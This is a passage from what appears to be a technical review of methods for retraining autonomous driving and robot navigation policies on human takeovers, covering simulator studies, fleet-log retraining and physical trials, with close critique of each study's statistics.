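A fair test would start every method from the same recordings and give each the same amount of human time, counting both watching and driving. Each supervisor would train every method in random order, without knowing which was which. Wu and colleagues hid the identity of the methods in their Hug-DRL study, and Peng and colleagues randomized the order, so both precautions are practical. The researchers would pick the final policy on one set of maps and test it on another.

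Each method has to be run several times. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, detecting a true difference of 15 points four times out of five takes about eight runs of each method. At 50 minutes a run, each method needs just under seven hours of supervision. Repeating the comparison with a program as the expert would take little effort and show how much of the result depended on the human, though it could not replace the human runs.

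Studies should report the distance driven, the number of separate collisions and the time spent in contact, for both training and testing. They should also report the number and duration of takeovers, and list earlier recordings separately. Swapping the data between methods, as Mandlekar and colleagues did, would require no further human time.

Researchers should first try to reproduce each older method's published score with its original settings and control device. If HACO had reached its published 83% again with a wheel and the old learning rate, its 13.9% would mostly reflect a poor choice of settings or device. If it had not, the 83% would be in doubt, which would be more useful for readers to know than one more result in a table.

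## Takeovers used to retrain end-to-end driving models, 2023–2026

The HACO and PVP novices trained while they drove, so the person supervising could soon see whether a correction had worked. Carmakers cannot easily train this way, because their cars run a fixed program and the drivers want to get somewhere rather than teach the model. But the cars can record each takeover. Engineers then retrain the model on these recordings, using their own computers, and send it to the cars as an update.

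The model is also much larger. Kelly and colleagues' novice took seven numbers as input, while the model that Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained in *Improving While Deployed* takes seven camera views and lidar scans and has about 140 million parameters. It is an *end-to-end driving model*, a single network trained to turn sensor input into a planned path or controls. Such a model has already learned ordinary driving from recordings, and the takeovers are used to correct its faults.

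Logging takeovers takes little extra effort, because people have to supervise the cars anyway. But each situation may occur only once, and nobody records why the driver stepped in.

### Learning from a single disengagement

In *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning with One-Shot Disengagement Case*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2023) built simulated training experience from individual disengagements. Several of them continued this work in *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method that also infers why the driver took over.

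The simplest way to train the novice on a disengagement is to replay it in a simulator. But the other road users then repeat their recorded movements whatever the novice does, so it learns to respond to only that exact sequence of events. Simulated traffic that reacts to the novice gives more variety, but a cyclist who sped across the junction in the recording will probably yield in the simulation, which removes the cause of the takeover.

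DRARL tries to keep the cause and vary the rest:

1. A prediction network learns how traffic behaved in the novice's earlier training. For each nearby road user, it generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead.
2. The computer compares these with where the road user really went. If the estimated probability of that position is below 0.01%, the behavior counts as unfamiliar.
3. The reason for the takeover starts with a road user's first unfamiliar move and ends when the driver takes over. If nobody did anything unfamiliar, DRARL classes the takeover as casual and discards it.
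4. Otherwise, the novice practises in a simulation of the scene. In some episodes, the road user repeats the unfamiliar behavior. In others, a standard traffic model takes over that road user just before it begins.

The mixture in step 4 matters because a novice that met only reckless cyclists might learn to stop for every cyclist.

Zhou and colleagues sorted 2,843 robotaxi disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou. In CARLA, they rebuilt 100 cases of a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across the road and 100 of a car overtaking across the centre line and cutting back in sharply. The novice trained on fewer than 5% of the cases.

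| Training | Crossing: collided | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recording | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| DRARL with a randomly chosen start of the reason | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

A drive failed if the car collided or got stuck. The replay-trained novice never got stuck, since its success and collision rates add up to 100%. DRARL's novice got stuck in 18% of the crossing cases and 13% of the cut-in cases, so some of its safety came from hesitating. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless present the method as a way to avoid too much caution. The novice with a random start did much worse, getting stuck in 39% of the crossing cases. When practice began at the moment of the takeover, the novice hardly improved, because the mistake had already been made.

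The evidence that DRARL can recognise casual takeovers is weaker, because the test contained none. The researchers instead took 2,400 frames of ordinary driving and treated each as if the driver had intervened there. DRARL correctly found no reason for a takeover in 92.5% of them. The researchers do not report how often it discards a takeover that the novice's bad driving caused. It will discard one whenever the novice errs in familiar traffic, for example by drifting toward a kerb while other road users behave normally.

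A more direct way to filter takeovers is to rerun the same situation in simulation and check whether the planner fails again. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *DTCCL* with disengagements of autonomous buses on fixed routes, keeping the 756 cases in which the planner consistently failed. This can catch errors in familiar traffic, provided the simulator reproduces whatever went wrong.

Retraining the planner directly to imitate the drivers' corrections in these cases raised its overall score from 44.6 to 51.5 out of 100 in simulated tests on more than 2,500 past disengagements. The full method reached 69.7. It makes altered copies of each case, some still safe (for example, with irrelevant vehicles removed) and some unsafe (for example, with a braking car inserted ahead). The network learns to encode the original and its safe copy similarly and the unsafe copy differently. Most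 of the gain came from better progress along the route and more time to spare before possible collisions. The collision score rose only from 94.6 to 96.5. Yang and colleagues report a 48.6% improvement over direct retraining, but their scores work out to 35% over direct retraining and 56% over the original planner.

### Why ordinary drivers take over

How much filtering a fleet's logs need depends on why people take over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars had driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. About two thirds of the recordings come from factory systems, and the rest come from openpilot, an add-on system. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after the system disengaged.

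| What the driver was doing | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a traffic light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 16% |
| Continuing in the lane or behind another vehicle | 6,329 | 38% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

In 60% of the takeovers, the driver was starting a manoeuvre they had planned or that the system could not perform. These recordings are weak evidence of whether the system had been driving badly. The share should be lower for a model that can follow a route and stop at lights by itself. But if a driver suddenly decides to stop for coffee and takes over, the recording will still look like a correction.

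Even people watching the video often disagree about the reason for a takeover. When the research team relabelled 325 of the recordings without seeing the first labels, 79.4% of the labels matched. Cohen's kappa, which runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.53, which implies that about 56% of the labels would have matched by chance alone. An automatic filter trained on such labels would have trouble doing better.

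Takeovers during ordinary following are fairly predictable, though. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to simulate how a person would have approached the vehicle ahead during the second before each moment of assisted driving. The faster the assisted car closed the gap compared with this simulated driver, the more likely a takeover was in the next quarter of a second. This measure only slightly improved predictions based on the car's speed, its closing speed and the gap. A statistical model using all four ranked a moment just before a takeover above some other moment 76.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% without the simulated driver and 50% by chance.

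The recordings also show what a model would copy by imitating these drivers. A common measure of danger is the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 40 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

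The time to collision can keep falling even when a driver starts braking in good time, so we can't conclude that most of these drivers reacted too late. It starts to rise only when the car's deceleration relative to the vehicle ahead exceeds c²/s, where s is the gap and c is the closing speed. In the example above, that threshold is 2.5 metres per second squared, and braking takes a moment to reach it. The explanation makes little difference for training, because a novice that copies the recording perfectly will start braking when the driver did and get just as close to the vehicle ahead.

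Better planning cannot prevent some takeovers. Training a planner to brake for vehicles ahead does not help if it does not receive those vehicles as input. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those 323, the vehicle was plainly visible in the video but absent, late or inconsistent in the car's own data.

### Takeovers staged in simulators

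Few researchers outside the car industry have takeover logs. Many have staged takeovers in simulators instead, which also lets them control how noisy the takeovers are.

A program acts as the expert in two of these projects, TakeAD (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and TakeVLA (Gao, Liu and colleagues, *Learning from Mistakes*, 2026). People take over in *CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) and HiL-OBC (Shi, Liu and colleagues, *Learning from Human Driving*, 2026). The novices in CoReVLA and TakeVLA are *vision-language-action models*, which start from a network trained on images and text and can both drive and describe a scene in words.

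| Method | Expert | What starts a takeover | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TakeAD | Program | Predicted collision or a large difference in steering | 61.8 → 71.4 | 25% → 41% |
| CoReVLA | Person with a VR headset | The person's judgement | 53.3 → 72.2 | 20% → 50% |
| TakeVLA | Program | Failure to slow down, predicted collision or getting stuck | 84.8 → 89.7 | 65% → 74% |
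| HiL-OBC with the LMDrive model | Person with a keyboard | The person's judgement and a risk formula | 27.0 → 35.6 | – |

The first three rows come from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes in CARLA. Its driving score, out of 100, combines the distance completed with penalties for violations. A drive succeeds if it reaches the end on time without violations. CoReVLA used only Dev10, a small subset of these routes, and HiL-OBC used the long routes of another benchmark, LangAuto. Only the TakeAD and TakeVLA results are therefore directly comparable, though the two began with very different models.

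Both programmed experts are versions of PDM-Lite, which reads the exact positions of all vehicles from the simulator. In TakeAD, the expert takes over from the novice for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the novice's by more than 0.2. It monitors the drive without lapses in attention and never takes over casually. It still makes mistakes, so Liu and colleagues discard recordings in which it crashes, leaves the route or gets stuck.

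Fang and colleagues still use a human supervisor but avoid most unnecessary takeovers. The novice first drives alone. If it crashes or gets stuck, the simulator replays the scene while a person with a VR headset supervises and takes over when the situation becomes dangerous. These takeovers probably come earlier than those by everyday drivers in fleet logs, because the supervisor knows that the novice failed in every replayed scene.

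HiL-OBC combines human and robot gating. People can step in whenever they see a mistake, but the system also hands them control when the following sum exceeds a threshold:

0.2 · max(0, d_min − d) + 0.4 · |path error| + 0.4 · (1 − similarity)

The first term compares the distance to the nearest obstacle on the desired path (d_min) with the distance on the current path (d), and the last compares the car's state with the desired state. As a result, some of the "human" takeovers reflect weights that the researchers set by hand. The sum also combines distances with a unitless similarity, so measuring in feet instead of metres would change when people take over.

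**What the novice learns from the correction.** In each round, TakeAD first trains the novice to imitate the expert, on the new takeovers mixed with all the earlier data. Liu and colleagues call this step DAgger, but because only takeovers supply new labels, it is closer to HG-DAgger. A second step uses a preference loss similar to the one in *Predictive Preference Learning*. It compares the expert's action a_e with the novice's most likely action a_n and minimizes

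−log σ(β log π(a_e) − β log π(a_n) − γ) + log σ(−γ)

where π gives the novice's probability for an action, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the earlier loss, and β and γ are both 0.1. If the novice considers its own action ten times as likely as the expert's, the loss is about 0.13. Once the expert's action is the novice's first choice, a_e and a_n are the same and the loss is zero.

After one round, imitation alone had raised the success rate from 25.4% to 29.8%, preferences alone to 33.2%, and both together to 34.9%. The gap between the last two results is about four of the 220 routes, so it is weak evidence that the novice needs both steps. Performance stopped improving after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the novice's design, which does not register whether a traffic light is red or green. More corrections therefore cannot teach it to obey traffic lights.

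Bi and colleagues used interpolation to fill in the missing corrections for the seconds before a takeover. TakeVLA instead trains the novice to generate a warning that fits the cause, such as "Stop now to avoid a collision", for the second before each takeover. It gives the novice no driving label for that second. Because the novice drives according to the text it has just generated, the warning should make it brake earlier.

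Gao and colleagues then add training by trial and error. The novice generates eight responses to the same recorded moment, and a simple simulation plays out two seconds of each while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. A response earns more reward the closer it stays to the expert's path, and loses 30 points for every time step the car overlaps another vehicle. Training then favours the responses that scored above the average of the eight.

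These additions barely affected the success rate. In the first round, ordinary training on takeovers raised it from 64.8% to 68.5%, and the additions brought it to 68.8%, a difference of less than one route. They had a clearer effect on the average time to collision, which was 7.2 seconds before retraining, 7.6 with ordinary takeover training and 8.2 with the full method. Most of the second increase came from the warnings. After three rounds, the car was as fast relative to other traffic as it had been at the start, so the improvement did not come simply from driving slowly.

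The novice drove best when takeovers made up 20% of the training samples and worst when it trained only on takeovers, presumably because it began to forget ordinary driving.

CoReVLA has the largest gain in the table but the least evidence for it. Its success rates of 20% and 50% would correspond to two and five successes on ten routes. If three routes improved and none got worse, three random changes would all be improvements 1 time in 8. Fang and colleagues also report a lead of almost 8 points over the best earlier method, but they took that method's score from the full benchmark and their own from Dev10.

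HiL-OBC puts a small network beside the large driving model. The small network predicts what a human would do and the probability P that a human would take over, and the car carries out

P · (predicted human action) + (1 − P) · (large model's action)

If the large model outputs a steering value of −0.16, the small network predicts −0.34, and P is 0.8, the car steers at about −0.30. Steering corrections from inexperienced drivers were almost as useful as those from experienced drivers, with driving scores of 34.5 and 35.6 respectively.

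Shi and colleagues report that adding the small network raised the driving score of LMDrive, one of the large models they tried, by 32% on the long routes. They define the driving score as route completion multiplied by a violation score. With the small network, LMDrive averaged 54.8 for route completion and 0.650 for the violation score, and the product is 35.6, which matches the published driving score. Without it, the averages were 46.9 and 0.724, which gives 34.0, but the published score is 27.0. Both published scores could be correct, because an average of products need not equal the product of the averages. But if the researchers calculated the two scores in different ways, the real gain could be as small as 5%. The violation score also got worse on these routes, although the researchers claim fewer violations in the paper's summary. It improved on the shorter routes.

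### Retraining on logs from production cars

Ren and colleagues had recordings of drivers and safety testers taking over production vehicles, which the simulator studies lacked. The cars drove in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, and saved the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. After discarding damaged recordings, the researchers had 11,162 takeovers, or about 186 hours of driving.

Navigation problems, such as failing to take a right turn, made up 35.8% of the raw logs, lane changes 33.5%, and obstacle avoidance 22.3%. DRARL would probably discard many of the navigation cases as casual, because a car can miss its turn without any other road user behaving unusually.

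The model plans 32 possible paths for the next six seconds, picks one, and plans again a tenth of a second later. Retraining it to imitate the path the car actually took, which is the obvious method, would teach the model its own mistakes along with the driver's corrections. The six-second path that starts two seconds before a takeover contains two seconds of the model's mistake and then four seconds of the driver's correction. If the takeover was unnecessary, imitation would discourage driving that was good.

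**Moving the correction earlier.** For each moment before a takeover, Ren and colleagues create five alternative paths in which the driver's correction starts 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds sooner. If p(k) is the car's recorded position k seconds from now, the path shifted by Δ seconds is

p(k + Δ) − p(Δ)

The computer cuts off the first Δ seconds of the recording and moves the rest back so that it starts at the car's present position. If the driver swerved left two seconds into the recording, a shift of 1.5 seconds produces a path that swerves after half a second. Unlike interpolation, this keeps the driver's manoeuvre intact.

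Shifting a manoeuvre in time can put it in the wrong place on the road. At 10 metres per second, a shift of 1.5 seconds can start a turn 15 metres too soon, which may take the car over the kerb. In two of the researchers' four examples, some of the shifted paths leave the drivable area. The researchers drop any path whose initial speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or whose direction differs by more than 30 degrees, but these limits are loose and do not rule out paths that hit obstacles.

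The list of candidates therefore also includes the model's own 32 plans and three randomly stretched or compressed copies of each. With the five shifted paths and the recorded one, there are 134 candidates for every moment.

**Scoring the candidates.** A second network, the scorer, learns to rate these paths from two kinds of evidence. In ordinary driving, it should give the highest score to the candidate closest to what the car really did. In the six seconds before a takeover, this lesson has only a tenth of its usual weight, and a second loss applies:

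log(1 + exp(s_recorded − s_others))

where s_recorded is the score of the recorded path and s_others is a kind of average over the alternatives. The loss is 0.69 if the two are equal and 0.13 if the recorded path scores 2 points lower. It tells the scorer that something was wrong with the recorded path, but not which alternative would have been better. For that, the scorer has to rely on what it has learned from ordinary driving.

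Unnecessary takeovers still cause scoring errors, because the scorer treats every path that leads to a takeover as possibly bad. Two safeguards limit their effect. A candidate replaces the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if its score is more than 0.1 higher. The candidates also include the model's own plans, so if the car had been driving well, its original plan can be kept despite the takeover. In a sample of training batches, the scorer replaced 34% of the paths in this six-second window. Ren and colleagues do not report how many takeovers were unnecessary or how often the scorer handled those correctly.

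Finally, the driving model trains on the chosen paths. This changes only the parts that propose and select paths, not the parts that detect other vehicles, so retraining cannot fix the kind of perception failure that Wang and Zhou found. The scorer stays on the researchers' computers, so the updated model needs no extra computing power in the car.

**Results in reconstructed scenes.** The researchers tested the models in scenes from takeovers held out of training. They rebuilt these scenes with 4D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs so that a computer can render what the cameras would have seen from a different position. This makes the test closed-loop, meaning that the model's actions change what it sees next. The published percentages imply the following numbers of scenes.

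| Type of scene | Scenes | Original model | Direct imitation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Bypassing an obstacle | 49 | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

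Imitating the recorded takeovers improved the model overall, despite their faults. However, the model failed in five more cut-in scenes and one more bypass scene than before. These small losses could be due to chance, but copying a late reaction would also do the most harm in sudden events such as cut-ins.

The full method succeeded in 63 more scenes than the original model and 37 more than direct imitation. If the scenes are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for its lead over direct imitation is about 1.6 to 11 percentage points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of scenes.

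Ren and colleagues also tried simpler ways to use the same logs. Choosing targets by fixed rules gave a success rate of 75.1%, about the same as direct imitation. Training the driving model directly to earn high scores gave 77.3%. The researchers suggest that this model drifted toward paths unlike those the scorer had trained on, which made the scores less reliable. Dropping the two restrictions and replacing the recorded path whenever a candidate scored higher gave 79.4%, so most of the benefit does not depend on those restrictions.

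The 81.60% success rate is sensitive to the method's settings. It fell to 75.9%, hardly better than direct imitation, with three shifted paths instead of five, and to 78.6% with five random copies of each plan instead of three. Going from one shifted path to three had added less than a point, so the longest shifts, of 2 and 2.5 seconds, may be the most valuable. But each setting has only one published result, and training the same model twice might also produce differences of a few points. All these variants ran on the same test scenes as the final comparison, so if the researchers used those results to choose the settings, 81.60% is somewhat inflated.

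The test also leaves out some of what drivers complained about. None of the five scene types covers navigation, the most common problem in the logs, and the published checks are for collisions and valid output, so a car that misses its turn might still pass. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so if the model brakes earlier than the original car did, the driver behind does not slow down. Similarly, an oncoming driver does not respond when the model gives way.

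Every test scene came from a takeover, so the results do not show whether the model still drives as well as before when nothing unusual happens. There is a real risk that it does not. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two driving planners with new recordings of expert driving, one type of scene at a time. In 24 runs, no update method measurably improved on the original planner in closed-loop tests. For one of the planners, the predicted paths moved closer to the recorded ones in 6 of 12 runs, but its driving in simulation got worse in all 12.

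Those updates did not use takeovers, and learning one type of scene after another makes forgetting more likely. Ren and colleagues trained on all their logs together, kept the recorded paths for ordinary driving and left most of the network unchanged, which should all help limit forgetting. But they report no closed-loop test on ordinary scenes and no road test of the retrained model, whereas a model retrained with World Engine, another method that uses fleet logs, was tested on the road.

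## What carried over to real vehicles

Ren and colleagues recorded takeovers on real roads but tested their retrained model only in reconstructed scenes. Other groups have run their policies on physical vehicles, from a delivery robot in a corridor to a production car in Shanghai. A successful physical trial can show any of three things:

- A policy trained in a simulator can drive a physical vehicle.
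- People can run the training itself on a physical vehicle.
- A person can take over safely when a partly trained policy makes a mistake at road speed.

Deploying a policy trained in a simulator, training a slow robot through takeovers, and training a car in traffic each need separate evidence. A policy trained entirely in a simulator doesn't need a human to take over on the road while it still drives badly. A slow robot can learn from takeovers without putting its supervisor under much time pressure. Training a car in traffic with HG-DAgger would require both training on the vehicle and safe takeovers at speed.

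### From the simulator to a ground robot

Chen Lv's group developed Hug-DRL and PHIL in a driving simulator, then moved on to a ground vehicle in *Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Sim-to-Real Transfer for Autonomous Navigation* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The method learns from a reward and from a person's interventions and demonstrations, and interventions also change the reward. Hu, Huang and colleagues later compared it with HG-DAgger and their own method, SAGE, on a small ground robot in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

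SAGE is robot-gated and works as follows.

1. A set of neural networks, called a world model, predicts what will happen over the next few steps if the novice carries out its intended actions. It estimates the probability ĉ of a collision or other violation, and an uncertainty σ̂.
2. The computer combines these into a risk score, F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂, where β is between 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues call this score "fear".
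3. The computer also measures how far the world model's last prediction was from what really happened. They call this error "curiosity".
4. The takeover threshold is τ_max − ρ(τ_max − τ_min), where ρ rises from 0 to 1 as recent prediction errors grow.
5. If F exceeds the threshold, an expert drives for a short time, and the novice learns from that stretch.

If β is 0.5, the predicted probability of a violation is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.4, then F is 0.3. With limits of 0.2 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 when ρ is 0.5, so the novice keeps driving. In a less familiar place where ρ is 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.26, below F, and the expert takes over.

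The uncertainty term, as printed, has a weakness because it averages the spread each network predicts around its own answer but leaves out how far the networks' answers differ. If five networks predicted five different outcomes, each with a small spread, σ̂ would be small, but HG-DAgger's doubt would be large.

The robot had a lidar scanner with a 270-degree view and had to reach a goal a few metres away indoors. Each method had 20 attempts at each of four courses. The table gives the number of successful runs.

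| Method | Narrow gap | Large barrier | Obstacle crossing the path | Obstacle approaching, then cutting in | Total out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| HG-DAgger | 20 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 70 |
| Wu, Zhou and colleagues' method | 20 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 67 |
| Conventional planner, no learning | 20 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 58 |
| SAC, no expert | 13 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 47 |
| Behavioral cloning with a diffusion model | 14 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 33 |

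Learning from an expert's corrections helped on the physical robot. HG-DAgger succeeded in 23 more runs than SAC and in more than twice as many as behavioral cloning. Wu, Zhou and colleagues' method did about as well as HG-DAgger, so the results don't show that its reward function added anything to plain imitation of the corrections. But Hu and colleagues ran both methods as baselines and may have tuned them less carefully than SAGE.

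All ten failures were HG-DAgger's. If SAGE and HG-DAgger were equally reliable, the chance of that would be about 1 in 1,000, so SAGE's lead is unlikely to come from luck in individual runs. However, the runs repeat the same four courses, so one fault in a trained policy could account for several failures.

Hu and colleagues also built a full-scale copy of the robot's surroundings in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with the same obstacle layout and obstacle vehicle movements. This makes the trial a better test of whether policies can cope with real sensors and motors than of whether they can handle unfamiliar courses. The distances were also short. SAGE's 80 runs covered about 515 metres in total, at average speeds of 0.35 to 0.46 metres per second.

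The account of the physical tests does not identify the expert. In Hu and colleagues' simulated experiments, the experts were programs. One of them had learned from human demonstrations and corrections through HG-DAgger, so SAGE's novice learned from the human indirectly, through that program.

*Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) took a human-guided policy from simulation to a real autonomous vehicle. It describes two aids to the transfer. Domain randomization varies the simulator's conditions during training so that the policy does not depend on any one of them, and a denoised semantic input gives the type of object at each point instead of its exact appearance. The abstract reports a successful deployment and a 14% performance gain over an earlier human-guided method, but the 14% comes from a comparison on three driving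 tasks and does not measure how much better the real vehicle drove.

### Training on the robot itself

Hu and colleagues continued to train SAGE on the physical robot. On the course where an obstacle crossed the robot's path, the expert usually stopped abruptly to avoid a collision. Over nine rounds of driving and retraining, the novice learned to steer behind the obstacle instead. Imitating the expert alone would not have encouraged this, but SAGE also rewards progress toward the goal. Hu and colleagues do not say whether the 20 scored runs came after this extra training, or whether the other methods received any.

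Peng, Liu and Zhou trained two robots without any simulator in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. Their method, PVP4Real, adds behavioral cloning to PVP, so the novice minimizes

−Q(s, a) − log π(a_h | s)

where a is the novice's own action, and the second term applies only to steps that the human drove. The first term favours actions with high values, and the second keeps the novice close to what the human did.

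A four-wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics had to drive along a corridor about 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, past obstacles and people. Its only inputs were colour and depth images. A person watched and corrected it with a joystick. The robot made five decisions a second and trained for 2,000 steps, or just under seven minutes of supervision. Including computing time, the session took less than 15 minutes.

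| Corridor task, 20 trials each | Behavioral cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight with no obstacles | 25% | 100% |
| Pass a fixed obstacle | 50% | 85% |
| Pass a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop when a person suddenly appears, then continue | 60% | 100% |

The cloned policy often got stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall. Pomerleau saw the same fault in 1990. A person correcting the robot gives it examples of recovery as soon as it needs them.

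In a second task, a robot had to follow a person across an empty car park at a distance of about 4 metres. A separate program detected the person, and the novice received only the position and size of a box around them. The Coco robot succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, depending on how the person moved. A four-legged Unitree Go2 robot succeeded in every trial. These included 20 in which the person walked off sharply to one side, a movement nobody had demonstrated in training and on which the cloned policy failed all 20 times.

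The cloning baseline had about 2,000 steps of human driving. PVP4Real also had 2,000 steps, but the novice drove some of them, so it did better with less human driving. This supports training on corrections over training on ordinary demonstrations. But the trial did not test HG-DAgger or the original PVP on the robots, so it does not settle whether using PVP4Real's values works better than only imitating the corrections.

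Twenty trials are also too few to trust the emergency stop. A robot that succeeds 20 times out of 20 could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. A person can usually step out of the way of a delivery robot in a corridor, but missing one emergency stop in seven would be disastrous in a car. The researchers say their method makes training safer, but they do not report how often the robots hit anything during training.

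Kendall et al. and Kelly et al. had already trained driving policies on full-size cars. The robot trials added real obstacles and people, but used much lighter vehicles at lower speeds.

### Retrained cars on the road

Two studies have tested cars on the road after further training, though neither offers much evidence about human corrections. In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used data that an experimental car collected while driving. They wanted to guarantee that more training would not make the car perform worse, a guarantee that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks. They report that the car matched or outperformed its default self-driving policy at every stage of training, and they demonstrated the car at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing.

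The comparison was with an existing driving program, and the abstract does not mention human takeovers as a source of training data. The result supports learning from a car's own experience, but it does not show whether a person's corrections would have made that learning faster or safer.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Engine*, tested a production-scale system from Huawei, which runs on more than a million vehicles. They first trained a model on about 80,000 hours of driving from test fleets and customers' cars. They then looked for its weaknesses without waiting for anyone to take over:

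1. The model plans a path for each recorded scene, and a simple simulator checks whether that path would hit something or leave the road.
2. A computer reconstructs the failed scenes so that it can render camera images from new positions.
3. Another model generates different behavior for the surrounding traffic, such as a more aggressive cut-in.
4. The driving model practises in these scenes by reinforcement learning, with rewards for safety, comfort and progress. A penalty for moving too far from the original model helps it keep its ordinary driving skills.

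The human driving in *World Engine* comes from the original recordings, and the method gives extra weight to moments when the model deviates a lot from that driving. But no person demonstrates how to correct the model's mistakes. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction, classing *World Engine* with methods that rely mainly on simulated rewards or generated demonstrations.

A smaller experiment on public data suggests why practice in simulation may be worthwhile. The original model got through 73.7% of rare, dangerous scenes. Ordinary supervised training on recordings of such scenes raised this only to 74.5%, while the full method reached 88.9%. Recordings of difficult scenes may therefore help little if the model just imitates them. The comparison does not show that generated scenes are better than human corrections, because these recordings were not takeovers.

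Li, Chen and colleagues road-tested the models in Shanghai in an AITO M9, a large SUV. The car drove a 65-kilometre route of urban motorways and elevated roads twice by day, and a 70-kilometre route of town and residential streets once at night. The retrained model had no disengagements in about 200 kilometres. The original model needed one intervention, when it accelerated as a neighbouring car began to move into its lane.

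Testing both models in the same type of car on the same routes was sensible because it rules out many other explanations for a difference. But the original model needed one intervention and the retrained model needed none, which is a very small difference. If both models were equally likely to need help, there would be a 50% chance that the only intervention happened with the original one. Even if the retrained model needed an intervention every 67 kilometres on average, it would have a 5% chance of completing the test without one.

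If the original model really needs help once every 200 kilometres and the retrained one never does, about 1,000 kilometres with each would probably be enough to show the difference. If retraining only halves the rate, detecting the improvement with 80% probability would take at least 9,000 kilometres with each model. That is a lot of driving for a research project, but not for a manufacturer with a test fleet.

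The simulated tests are stronger evidence. They ran on the car's own computing hardware and covered the equivalent of about 3,000 kilometres. Collisions fell by 45.5% in 643 rare cut-in scenes. In 10,986 ordinary scenes, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2% and with fixed ones by 20.0%, so the training did not seem to worsen everyday driving.

### What developers document about takeovers

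Ren and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese manufacturer Changan, give the most direct account of a carmaker training on takeovers. They got about four million usable frames from the takeover logs. They intend the method for updates manufacturers can send to customers' cars.

*World Engine*, in which Huawei took part, documents large-scale use of fleet recordings, but not of the driver corrections in them. The paper also cites a 2022 Tesla presentation as an example of a "data engine", in which engineers respond to errors in production cars by collecting and relabeling data, retraining the model and redeploying it. An error in predicting another car's path can start this process without any driver taking over, so the description does not establish that Tesla trained on drivers' corrections.

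In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, researchers at Wayve, a British self-driving company, used takeovers in training only to end each episode. Wang and Zhou's dataset includes takeovers from openpilot, comma.ai's add-on system. They used the recordings to study drivers, not to retrain openpilot, so the recordings are not evidence of how comma.ai trains it.

Some projects use disengagements mainly to find difficult cases. In Yang and colleagues' bus method, a person must still notice the original problem, but the planner then learns from generated scenes without further human supervision.

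The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that researchers still mostly use feedback offline, as a fixed dataset for one stage of training. HG-DAgger was meant to repeat the cycle of feedback and training, so that each new novice would reveal new mistakes. This may be difficult with a large driving model. Li, Chen and colleagues found that several rounds of further training tended to make their smaller model unstable, and they do not know whether a larger one would be more stable. Haohan Yang and colleagues, also in Lv's group, address continual training in *Human-Guided Continual Learning for Multifaceted Improvement of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026). Ren and colleagues cite that paper when they describe takeover records as feedback from a deployed model's own driving.

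A manufacturer's disengagement figures alone cannot show that training on takeovers works. If disengagements per kilometre fall by a third after an update, the manufacturer may also have improved the sensors, changed the routes, or told its safety drivers to be more patient. It may also have added a feature, such as stopping at traffic lights, that could prevent many takeovers even without training on corrections.

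A manufacturer could isolate the effect of the drivers' corrections by training two models from the same starting point, one with the corrections and one with an equal amount of ordinary driving. Safety drivers who did not know which model they were supervising could then test both on the same routes. Li, Chen and colleagues came close to this design, but they compared further training with no further training.

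### Taking over at speed

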